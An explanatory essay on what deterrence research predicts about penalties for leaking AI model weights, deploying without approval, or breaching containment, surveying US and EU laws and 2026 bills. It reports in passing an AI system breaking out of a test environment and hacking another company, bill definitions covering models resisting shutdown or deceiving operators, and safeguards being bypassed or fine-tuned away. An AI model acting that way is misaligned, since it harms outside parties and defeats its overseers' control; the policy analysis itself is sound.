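# What deterrence research predicts about penalties for leaking, deploying or failing to contain dangerous AI models

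## The three offences and the vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Criminal law uses it against theft and assault, and in 2026 US lawmakers proposed using it against people and companies that leak, deploy or lose control of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Bernie Sanders called for 20-year prison terms for developers who keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fine companies up to $20 million a day. Whether such threats would change behaviour depends on who commits these acts and how the threat of punishment works.

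### Model weights and dangerous models

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. But the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

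As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once they are public. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also loses the ability to watch for abuse and fix a flaw for every user at once, as it can with a model on its own servers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, then share the altered version.

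Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders audit the models, do research on them, or run them where sensitive data must stay on the premises. Publication is therefore an offence only when it lacks permission from the developer or the law. Theft of a closed model could be worse than an open release, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or business to protect by using them safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is reassuring, but it leaves few cases from which to learn who would steal weights and why.

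"Dangerous" has a fairly specific meaning in this debate. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) built its scenarios for the US government around much the same fears, including the theft of model weights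 by a foreign actor.

These dangers vary by offence. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. On that view, the main worry about leaked weights is what people will do with them, and loss of control is chiefly a worry about models that escape their limits while the developer still holds them.

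### The three offences

**Unauthorized weight release** means copying or publishing a model's weights without the developer's permission or legal authority. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that powerful models should belong to everyone. She copies the weights of an unreleased model and posts them on a file-sharing site, where several thousand people download them before the company notices. The offence is complete within hours, and even a quick arrest would not remove the downloaded copies.

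**Unsanctioned deployment** means putting a model into use, inside or outside the company, without a required approval or against an order. Suppose the law requires an outside safety review before launch. The review is three weeks late, a competitor has just released its own model, and the company opens the new system to customers anyway. Unlike a leak, this offence continues until the company ends it, which it can do on any day, so a daily fine suits it. The House of Representatives bill uses "deploy" more narrowly, to cover making a model available to third parties, other than mainly for development or testing. A company that used an unapproved model for its own research would not be deploying it in the bill's sense. The bill deals with internal use separately, through the safety framework that large developers would have to publish and follow.

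**Containment breach** means that a model, or a person handling it, crosses the technical limits meant to keep the model isolated. Suppose a team is testing a model's hacking skills on machines with no internet access. A technician switches off a network filter to install software and forgets to switch it back on. While working on its task, the model finds the open connection and reaches servers outside the company. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

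Under the House of Representatives bill, stolen weights and loss of control both count as "critical safety incidents". That grouping is sensible for reporting but less helpful for predicting what a penalty would do, because the engineer and the company in these examples each made a choice that the threat of a penalty might have changed, whereas the technician forgot.

### Who the offender might be

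The offender may be a lone insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, including contractors. It may also be an outside thief. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. A company can offend as a legal person, and the executive who gave the order can be an offender too. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, may also commit the forbidden act without any human having asked for it.

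A threat of punishment works only on someone who knows of it, weighs it against what the act would bring, and is able to behave differently. Few of these offenders meet all three conditions. A foreign intelligence officer may know American law and still expect never to face an American court. A company can weigh a fine carefully, but its shareholders pay it, and the manager who made the decision may have left by then. The executive facing a personal penalty is probably closest to the calculating offender described in textbooks, being well advised, with time to think and a lot to lose. The forgetful technician weighed nothing at the time, but a penalty could still have influenced the company's earlier decision about whether to pay for a second person to check the filter.

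No court can fine or imprison an AI agent, so the sanction has to fall on somebody else. California's November 2026 lawsuit over the July hack, for example, is against OpenAI, as International Business Times UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Certainty, severity and celerity

The theory of deterrence goes back to two philosophers of the eighteenth century, the Italian Cesare Beccaria and the Englishman Jeremy Bentham. Beccaria held that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one if it is sure to follow. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of the modern evidence, sets out the concepts that have come down from them:

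- *Certainty* is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction.
- *Severity* is how costly the sanction is to whoever receives it.
- *Celerity*, or immediacy, is how soon the sanction follows the offence.

Certainty is the product of several probabilities. The authorities must catch the offender, prosecute and win a conviction, and the court must then impose a sanction. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, about 24% of offences end in a sanction. Multiplying the overall probability by the severity of the sanction gives the *expected penalty*. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years have the same expected penalty, one year, but they may not deter equally well.

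One reason they may not is that courts impose only part of the cost. An *informal sanction* is a loss that no court orders, such as a job, a reputation or a circle of friends, and Nagin observes that it may far exceed the formal penalty and may begin with the arrest. A fuller sum for the offender is therefore:

expected cost = P(caught) × [informal cost + P(sentenced, if caught) × cost of the sentence]

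In an invented example, being caught would end an engineer's career, which she regards as being as bad as four years in prison. The chance of being caught is 30%, and half of those caught also receive a two-year sentence. Her expected penalty is 0.3 × (4 + 0.5 × 2), or the equivalent of 1.5 years in prison. Doubling the sentence raises it to 1.8 years, while doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 3. A longer sentence adds proportionally less for people with more to lose outside court, and AI engineers tend to have well-paid careers to lose. Someone who expects a leak to bring admirers and job offers may face only a small informal penalty, or even gain overall from the informal consequences.

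A case from the autumn of 2026 shows how early informal sanctions can arrive. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an engineer was arrested on 9 October and that the company dismissed him the same day, before any trial. The charge concerns the interception of conversations and carries up to five years in prison (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken any weights (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The law presumes him innocent, and no plea had been reported by mid-October. Informal sanctions can be very swift partly because nobody has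 to prove anything first, and for the same reason they can fall on an innocent person.

Celerity, the speed of punishment, is the least studied of the concepts, and its effect depends on the penalty. Delay weakens the threat of a fine, because a company can use the money until it pays. But delay may make the threat of prison stronger, since a person who dreads a sentence for years may suffer more than one who serves it at once. As Nagin notes, it can be rational to want to get an unpleasant punishment over with.

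### What else punishment is for

*General deterrence* is the effect of a threatened punishment on people who have not yet offended. Criminologists distinguish it from *specific deterrence*, the effect of being punished on the same person's later conduct, and from *incapacitation*, which means physically or legally stopping an offender from acting again, for instance with a prison sentence or a ban on working in the industry. Incapacitation can prevent many burglaries by someone who would otherwise break into a house every week. It does much less against someone who has already posted a model's weights, because strangers now have them and can use them to cause further harm. It is more useful against a company that keeps an unapproved model running, because an order to shut the model down stops the offence.

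Other purposes of punishment do not depend on changing anyone's behaviour. *Retribution* is punishing an offender because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong. *Denunciation*, which Canada's Criminal Code lists among the aims of sentencing, is using a sentence to express publicly how seriously society takes the act. A lawmaker can favour a long prison term for either reason without believing that it will prevent any leaks. The Sanders proposal would put the penalty on a par with that for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. That comparison is about how grave the act is and does not show how an engineer or executive would respond to the penalty. Nagin concludes from the research on street crime that the case for lengthy sentences has to rest on retribution, because the evidence that they deter is too weak.

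### Having a penalty and raising one

The question "Do penalties deter?" combines two others: how much crime there would be with no penalty, and how much less there would be if today's penalty went up. Nagin explains the difference with a graph of the crime rate against sentence length. Two curves start at the same point, where the sentence is zero, and meet again at the current sentence, so the current penalty prevents the same amount of crime on both. Beyond that point, one curve keeps falling steadily, so a longer sentence prevents more crime, while the other is almost flat, so a longer sentence achieves very little. Knowing that the current penalty works is therefore not enough to tell which curve is correct.

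Denmark in 1944 gives an idea of what happens when the chance of being caught falls close to zero. In September of that year the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes, which visible policing helps keep down, rose sharply and at once, while fraud changed less. This is imperfect evidence, because the country was under occupation and the arrests removed the chance of being caught but left the penalties in law. Still, it suggests that having some enforcement matters a great deal for certain crimes and less for others. Copying weights is more like fraud than robbery in one respect, because an insider does it where a patrol would never see it.

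Most of the proposed AI penalties would increase an existing threat. An engineer in the United States who takes a company's weights already risks prosecution for stealing trade secrets and the end of their career, and a company whose model does damage already risks being sued. A 20-year maximum sentence would have to deter people whom these risks have not deterred. Where the law does not yet require approval to launch a model, there is no existing penalty for launching without it. Introducing one could therefore have a larger effect, but only if someone can detect the launch.

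## Penalties in force and penalties proposed

An engineer who secretly copies an American developer's weights for someone else's benefit already risks up to ten years in prison, or up to fifteen if it is for a foreign government. A company that launches a dangerous model usually risks a fine at most, and in much of the United States no AI-specific law forbids the launch. Most recent bills in Congress deal with companies that launch dangerous models.

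Those bills belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Taking weights: the law in force

Two federal offences cover the theft of trade secrets. A file of unreleased weights should qualify as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The broader offence, *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, covers anyone who takes, copies, downloads, uploads or sends a secret without authorization, or knowingly receives a stolen one. It carries up to ten years in prison and, for an individual, a fine of up to $250,000, according to *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Doyle, 2014), a Congressional Research Service overview.

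The second offence, economic espionage, applies when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 set the maximum prison term at 15 years. In 2013, Congress raised the maximum fine for an individual from $500,000 to $5 million. These maximums apply to each count, and prosecutors can charge several counts for one theft, so the theoretical total can exceed a lifetime, though actual sentences are usually far shorter.

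Trade-secret law applies more clearly to some leakers than to others. Under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to use the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. An employee who sells model weights to a competitor plainly meets that test. An employee who posts them online on principle could argue that she didn't intend to benefit anyone economically. Prosecutors would probably reply that giving thousands of people a very valuable product does benefit them economically. An economic espionage charge would avoid that dispute, but it applies only when a foreign government is involved.

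Organizations can also commit these offences. For economic espionage, the U.S. Code allows a fine of up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater, including the research costs the thief avoided. If a company stole a model worth $300 million on a foreign government's behalf, the fine could reach $900 million. Neither offence carries a duty to report, audit or inspect. Enforcement starts when the owner notices and reports the theft, or when investigators discover it another way.

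The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, carries up to five years in prison for a first offence of obtaining valuable information through unauthorized access, and up to ten for deliberately damaging a computer. It covers outsiders more fully than employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorized access under the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. An engineer whose job gives her access to a model's weights may therefore commit no hacking offence by copying them, whatever she plans to do with them.

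Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully exports controlled technology without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the controls. The Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

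In June 2026 the department used the same body of law against two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the order came after the government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month and the models returned. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models without any court convicting or fining anybody, and much faster than punishment usually takes effect.

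### Fines on developers: California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft as one if nobody has been hurt.

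AI companies may face more outside checks. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of these companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the bar on deployment and brought the rest of the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can charge them for its running costs.

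The European Union's AI Act sets heavier fines and applies them to careless as well as intentional violations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

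Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. So a European provider can break the law by guarding its weights badly, even if nobody steals them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider for refusing any of these.

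### Prison for building or deploying: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The idea of jailing people for releasing AI models predates the current bills. In 2024 Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violators. Its report did not represent the government's view.

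The heaviest current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. They released the text on 23 September, still without a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The act would ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before deploying a model to the public.

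A person who broke or tried to get round these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Common Dreams, this means losing the right to do business.

Developers could tell more easily whether the pause applied to them than whether the ban did. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in training that a company can work out before it starts. The ban depends on judgement. Stan describes the bill as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment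 of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Casar also spoke of banning systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Engineers could honestly disagree about whether a model met such definitions, so a 20-year sentence could threaten people who did not think they were breaking the law.

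The sponsors mostly cite the size of the danger and the failure of voluntary promises. Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not merely ease off the accelerator. Casar called advanced AI less regulated than the average food truck. The announcement cites the July 2026 OpenAI hack, along with pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards. It says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour its pledge. These arguments support binding rules with some penalty attached, but the announcement's only argument for the length of the prison sentence is a comparison with nuclear weapons.

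Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. On the day of the announcement, two other House members introduced the much milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### Does nuclear law support the 20-year figure?

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill described its maximum sentence of 20 years as similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and Casar called it the same. The nuclear penalty is harsher, since even its minimum sentence is longer than 20 years. *42 USC 2122* forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets the penalty at 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. The minimum rises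 to 30 years if the offender uses the weapon or threatens to, and life imprisonment is mandatory if a death results.

Some related nuclear offences do carry 20 years. One, under *18 USC 832*, is helping the weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power", a term that covers designated terrorist organizations and states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. A general provision also covers breaches of nuclear law that have no penalty of their own. Its maximum is usually two years and rises to 20 only if the offender meant to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation.

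Building or running a nuclear reactor without a licence may be a closer parallel to developing AI without permission. A wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if committed with the same hostile intent. The bill's maximum would be twice the ordinary ten years, and the sponsors' summaries mention no requirement of hostile intent.

Nuclear law also has a penalty that the AI bills mostly lack. Directors, officers and employees of firms that build or supply reactor components can personally be fined up to $25,000 for each day of a knowing and wilful violation, or imprisoned, if the violation seriously impaired a basic component or could have done so if undetected. The penalty applies to the people who make the decisions, even if no accident happens.

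### Daily fines for companies

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a model to others, if the computing power used to develop that model would cost more than $100 million. A company that violated the act could pay up to $2 million a day. A company that defied a Department of Homeland Security order to restrict or shut down a model after an incident could pay up to $20 million a day.

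The order would work faster than the fine. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, and the department would have five days to answer, during which the order would stay in force. Before imposing a fine, the department would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would also have to consider the company's good faith, its record and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. Minor or technical violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

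The act would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. These include a model interfering with its own shutdown, pursuing goals its developer never intended, gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An employee's theft of weights is not on the list. The list excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether the act would cover the July 2026 hack that its sponsors cite.

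The bill's sponsors argue mainly that the government needs the power to intervene. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the Anthropic models. The large fine is meant to make a shutdown order hard to ignore, which is a narrower aim than deterring every dangerous launch.

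An older Senate bill, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to punishing unsanctioned deployment itself. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would make developers put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for deploying a model without complying, or for refusing to take part, would be at least $1 million a day. Most of the other texts instead set a maximum fine and let officials decide the amount below it. As of June 2026, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

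S. 2938 also covers published weights, because the U.S. Senate text defines "deploy" to include a developer's release of an open-source system. A daily fine is poorly suited to publication, since the developer cannot end the offence by recalling the weights. The definition also seems unlikely to cover a rogue employee, because it refers to an action taken by the developer.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would impose smaller fines but require more outside checking. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models. Federally licensed auditors would look for safety problems, and developers would have to report any potential hazard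 the auditors found. The fine would be $1 million per violation. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to pursue violations. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, from July, also relies on developers' own safety frameworks and incident reports.

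### A fine for keeping quiet

Moran's other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text dates from June, would require some developers to report certain events to the Commerce Department. It would apply to developers whose models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. They would have seven days to report, or less if serious harm was imminent or under way. Reportable events include theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, a model's attempts to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and near misses that ended well only by luck. Failing to report could carry a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence.

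In exchange, the bill would protect companies that report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for emergencies and for enforcing the reporting duty, and prosecutors could still bring a case over the incident using evidence they obtained independently.

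Under this bill, a developer that lost its weights through bad security would owe nothing if it reported the theft on the sixth day, but could owe $100 million if it hid the theft for 50 days after the deadline. The protection would cover the developer but not the thief. Law-enforcement agencies could receive the report, which might lead to an early investigation of someone they would otherwise never have heard about.

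### Sanctions and blocked releases

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, addresses adversarial distillation rather than the copying of model weights. In adversarial distillation, a competitor sends a closed model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model can acquire many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. An April 2026 draft by Representative Bill Huizenga would have had the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that do this and consider putting them on a Commerce Department blacklist or imposing economic sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

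The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill unanimously, according to Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. The bill includes a public list of attackers. Maldonado supports it but warns that the list would probably be based on unverified disclosures from AI companies, and that the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. Sanctions can reach a foreign company whose staff will never appear in an American court, but they are less suited to an engineer in California.

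Two further drafts would let the government stop a release before it happens. One is a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026, which would give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could block certain models they judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

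Anthropic presented a draft AI safety bill to lawmakers in October. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the AI escaping human control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds to define catastrophic risk. A power to block still needs a penalty for companies that release a blocked model, but officials can use it while the harm is still avoidable.

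### The penalties side by side

| Law or bill | Status | Offender and offence | Heaviest penalty | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret theft | In force | Person or organization taking a secret for another's economic benefit | 10 years a count | None in the statute |
| Economic espionage | In force | Person or organization taking a secret for a foreign government | 15 years a count; for organizations, $10 million or three times the secret's value | None in the statute |
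| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Mainly outsiders who break in | 5 or 10 years for most first offences | None in the statute |
| Export Control Reform Act | In force | Anyone wilfully exporting controlled technology without a licence | 20 years and $1 million a violation | Licences, records, inspections |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developer failing to report or to follow its safety framework | $1 million a violation | Incident reports within 15 days |
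| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Large developer failing in similar duties | $1 million, then $3 million | Incident reports within 72 hours; state office |
| EU AI Act | Fines available since August 2026 | Provider of a general-purpose model breaking its duties, even by negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Incident reports, document requests, model evaluations |
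| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled September 2026 | Person or company breaking the ban or the pause | 20 years; loss of the right to do business | New department monitoring models at all stages |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Large company lacking a shutdown capability or defying an order | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | Incident reports within 15 days; audit or inspection after an order |
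| S. 2938 | In committee as of June 2026 | Developer deploying or publishing a model outside the testing programme | At least $1 million a day | Federal testing with access to code and weights |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Text dated June 2026 | Developer failing to report | $2 million a day | Reports within 7 days; subpoenas and inspection of records |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Large developer failing to report hazards or breaking other duties | $1 million a violation | Licensed outside auditors; incident reports |
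| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee | Foreign entity copying a closed model through its answers | Sanctions and trade blacklist | Government identification; public list |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | In negotiation, September 2026 | Developer of an unsafe advanced model | Blocked release; no text by mid-September | Safety tests, with the tester in dispute |
| Anthropic's draft | Presented October 2026 | Developer of a model posing an imminent catastrophe | Blocked release | Government finding of imminent risk |

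Existing prison terms cover theft, hacking and illegal export. Among the proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill clearly adds a new one, for building or deploying forbidden systems. These bills would leave the maximum penalty for an employee who leaks an ordinary frontier model much the same. Companies that deploy without permission would face fines or a blocked launch. For a containment breach, the usual offence is failing to report it or failing to keep the means to stop it. Only the European law clearly makes weak security around a model punishable in itself.

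The provisions for detection are weaker than the penalties. Most of the texts rely on developers to report their own problems. The Kill Switch Act would require an audit only after the government had ordered a shutdown and the company had confirmed carrying it out. That audit would check compliance with the order and would be unlikely to uncover an incident the company had hidden. S. 2938 and the Great American AI Act would do more to detect problems, because government testers or outside auditors would examine models whether or not anyone had reported one.

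New York makes developers pay for their own supervision, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a department to monitor them. The Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act set fines of millions of dollars a day but provide no money for investigators or rewards for informants.

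## Certainty against severity: what the studies found

Raising a maximum sentence costs a legislature almost nothing at first, while catching more offenders means paying investigators every year. Economists and criminologists have spent half a century comparing how well longer sentences and stronger enforcement prevent crime, mostly with data on street crime. Most have concluded that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. Several mechanisms could explain this result, and only some of them would apply to an engineer or executive at an AI company.

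### Becker's model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more than they could by spending their time and effort on something else. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, on this view, but face different costs and benefits. In its barest form, the condition for offending is:

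gain > p × S

Here p is the probability of punishment and S is how bad the punishment would be for the offender. Suppose a rival company offers an engineer money for a set of weights, and she would accept at most two years in prison for that sum. If she expects a 10% chance of a ten-year sentence, p × S is one year, and she takes the offer. Doubling the chance to 20% raises the product to two years, and she no longer gains. Doubling the sentence to 20 years instead would have the same effect.

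The economist Gordon Tullock thought the choice between certainty and severity unimportant. In a passage quoted in *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, he asked why it should matter whether a criminal faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten. Becker reasoned that if offenders care only about the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and punish them very heavily, since police and courts cost money. He thought the savings helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction.

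### Why doubling the sentence may achieve less

Most people give less weight to a distant year in prison than to one that starts soon. Economists express this as a discount rate. At 10% a year, applied continuously, a sentence of s years counts as (1 − e^(−0.1s)) ÷ 0.1 undiscounted years. A five-year sentence then counts as 3.9 years and a 20-year sentence as 8.6, because the last year of the longer sentence counts for only about a seventh as much as the first.

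| Chance of punishment | Sentence | Weight of sentence | Expected penalty | Compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 3.9 | 0.4 | – |
| 10% | 20 years | 8.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 times |
| 40% | 5 years | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4 times |

Making the sentence four times as long therefore multiplies the expected penalty by 2.2, while making punishment four times as likely multiplies it by four. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, discount in whole-year steps. Their formula gives weights of 4.2 for the shorter sentence and 9.4 for the longer one, which is almost the same ratio.

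They also show that whenever suffering grows more slowly than the sentence, as it does with discounting, raising the chance of punishment by a given percentage deters more than lengthening the sentence by the same percentage. This could also happen if the first year is the worst, because of humiliation and the stigma of having been in prison at all. In their example, an offender suffers 200 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. A 50% chance of ten years therefore means 145 units of expected suffering. Making the sentence a fifth longer raises this to 155, while making punishment a fifth more likely raises it to 174. For a person who finds each year harder to bear than the last, lengthening the sentence deters more.

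Attitudes to risk can also determine whether certainty or severity deters more. A long sentence that courts rarely impose is more of a gamble than a short one they often impose, even if both average out at the same length. People who like risk mind that gamble less, so certainty deters them more, while cautious people fear it more, so severity deters them more. Becker reasoned that if certainty deters offenders more than severity, as judges commonly believed, then offenders must like risk. Discounting the future can produce the same pattern even if offenders don't like risk, but only for prison, because a fine paid at once has no distant years to discount. A cautious executive might therefore respond more to a doubled personal fine than to a doubled chance of having to pay it.

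Offenders also respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs widely from the actual risk, according to *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025). Many people don't know the penalties either, and a longer maximum cannot deter someone who is unaware of it. In a 1968 California study cited in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016), 62% of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for various serious crimes, compared with 25% of the rest of the population. But people also tend to overestimate rare dangers. Where offenders think detection is very unlikely, even a small rise in the perceived chance could change behaviour a lot, according to *Crime deterrence* (Mapping Ignorance, 2017), a summary of the economic research.

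Informal sanctions are another reason certainty matters more than severity, because most of them follow from being caught, whatever the sentence. Mapping Ignorance notes that repeat offenders are already known as criminals. These sanctions should therefore matter most to people with clean records.

### Five studies of heavier penalties

Early research compared crime rates and punishments across American states. It could not show whether punishment reduced crime or crime changed punishment, because a crime wave can overload the courts or provoke tougher laws. Nagin relies instead on five studies that compare similar people or places facing different penalties.

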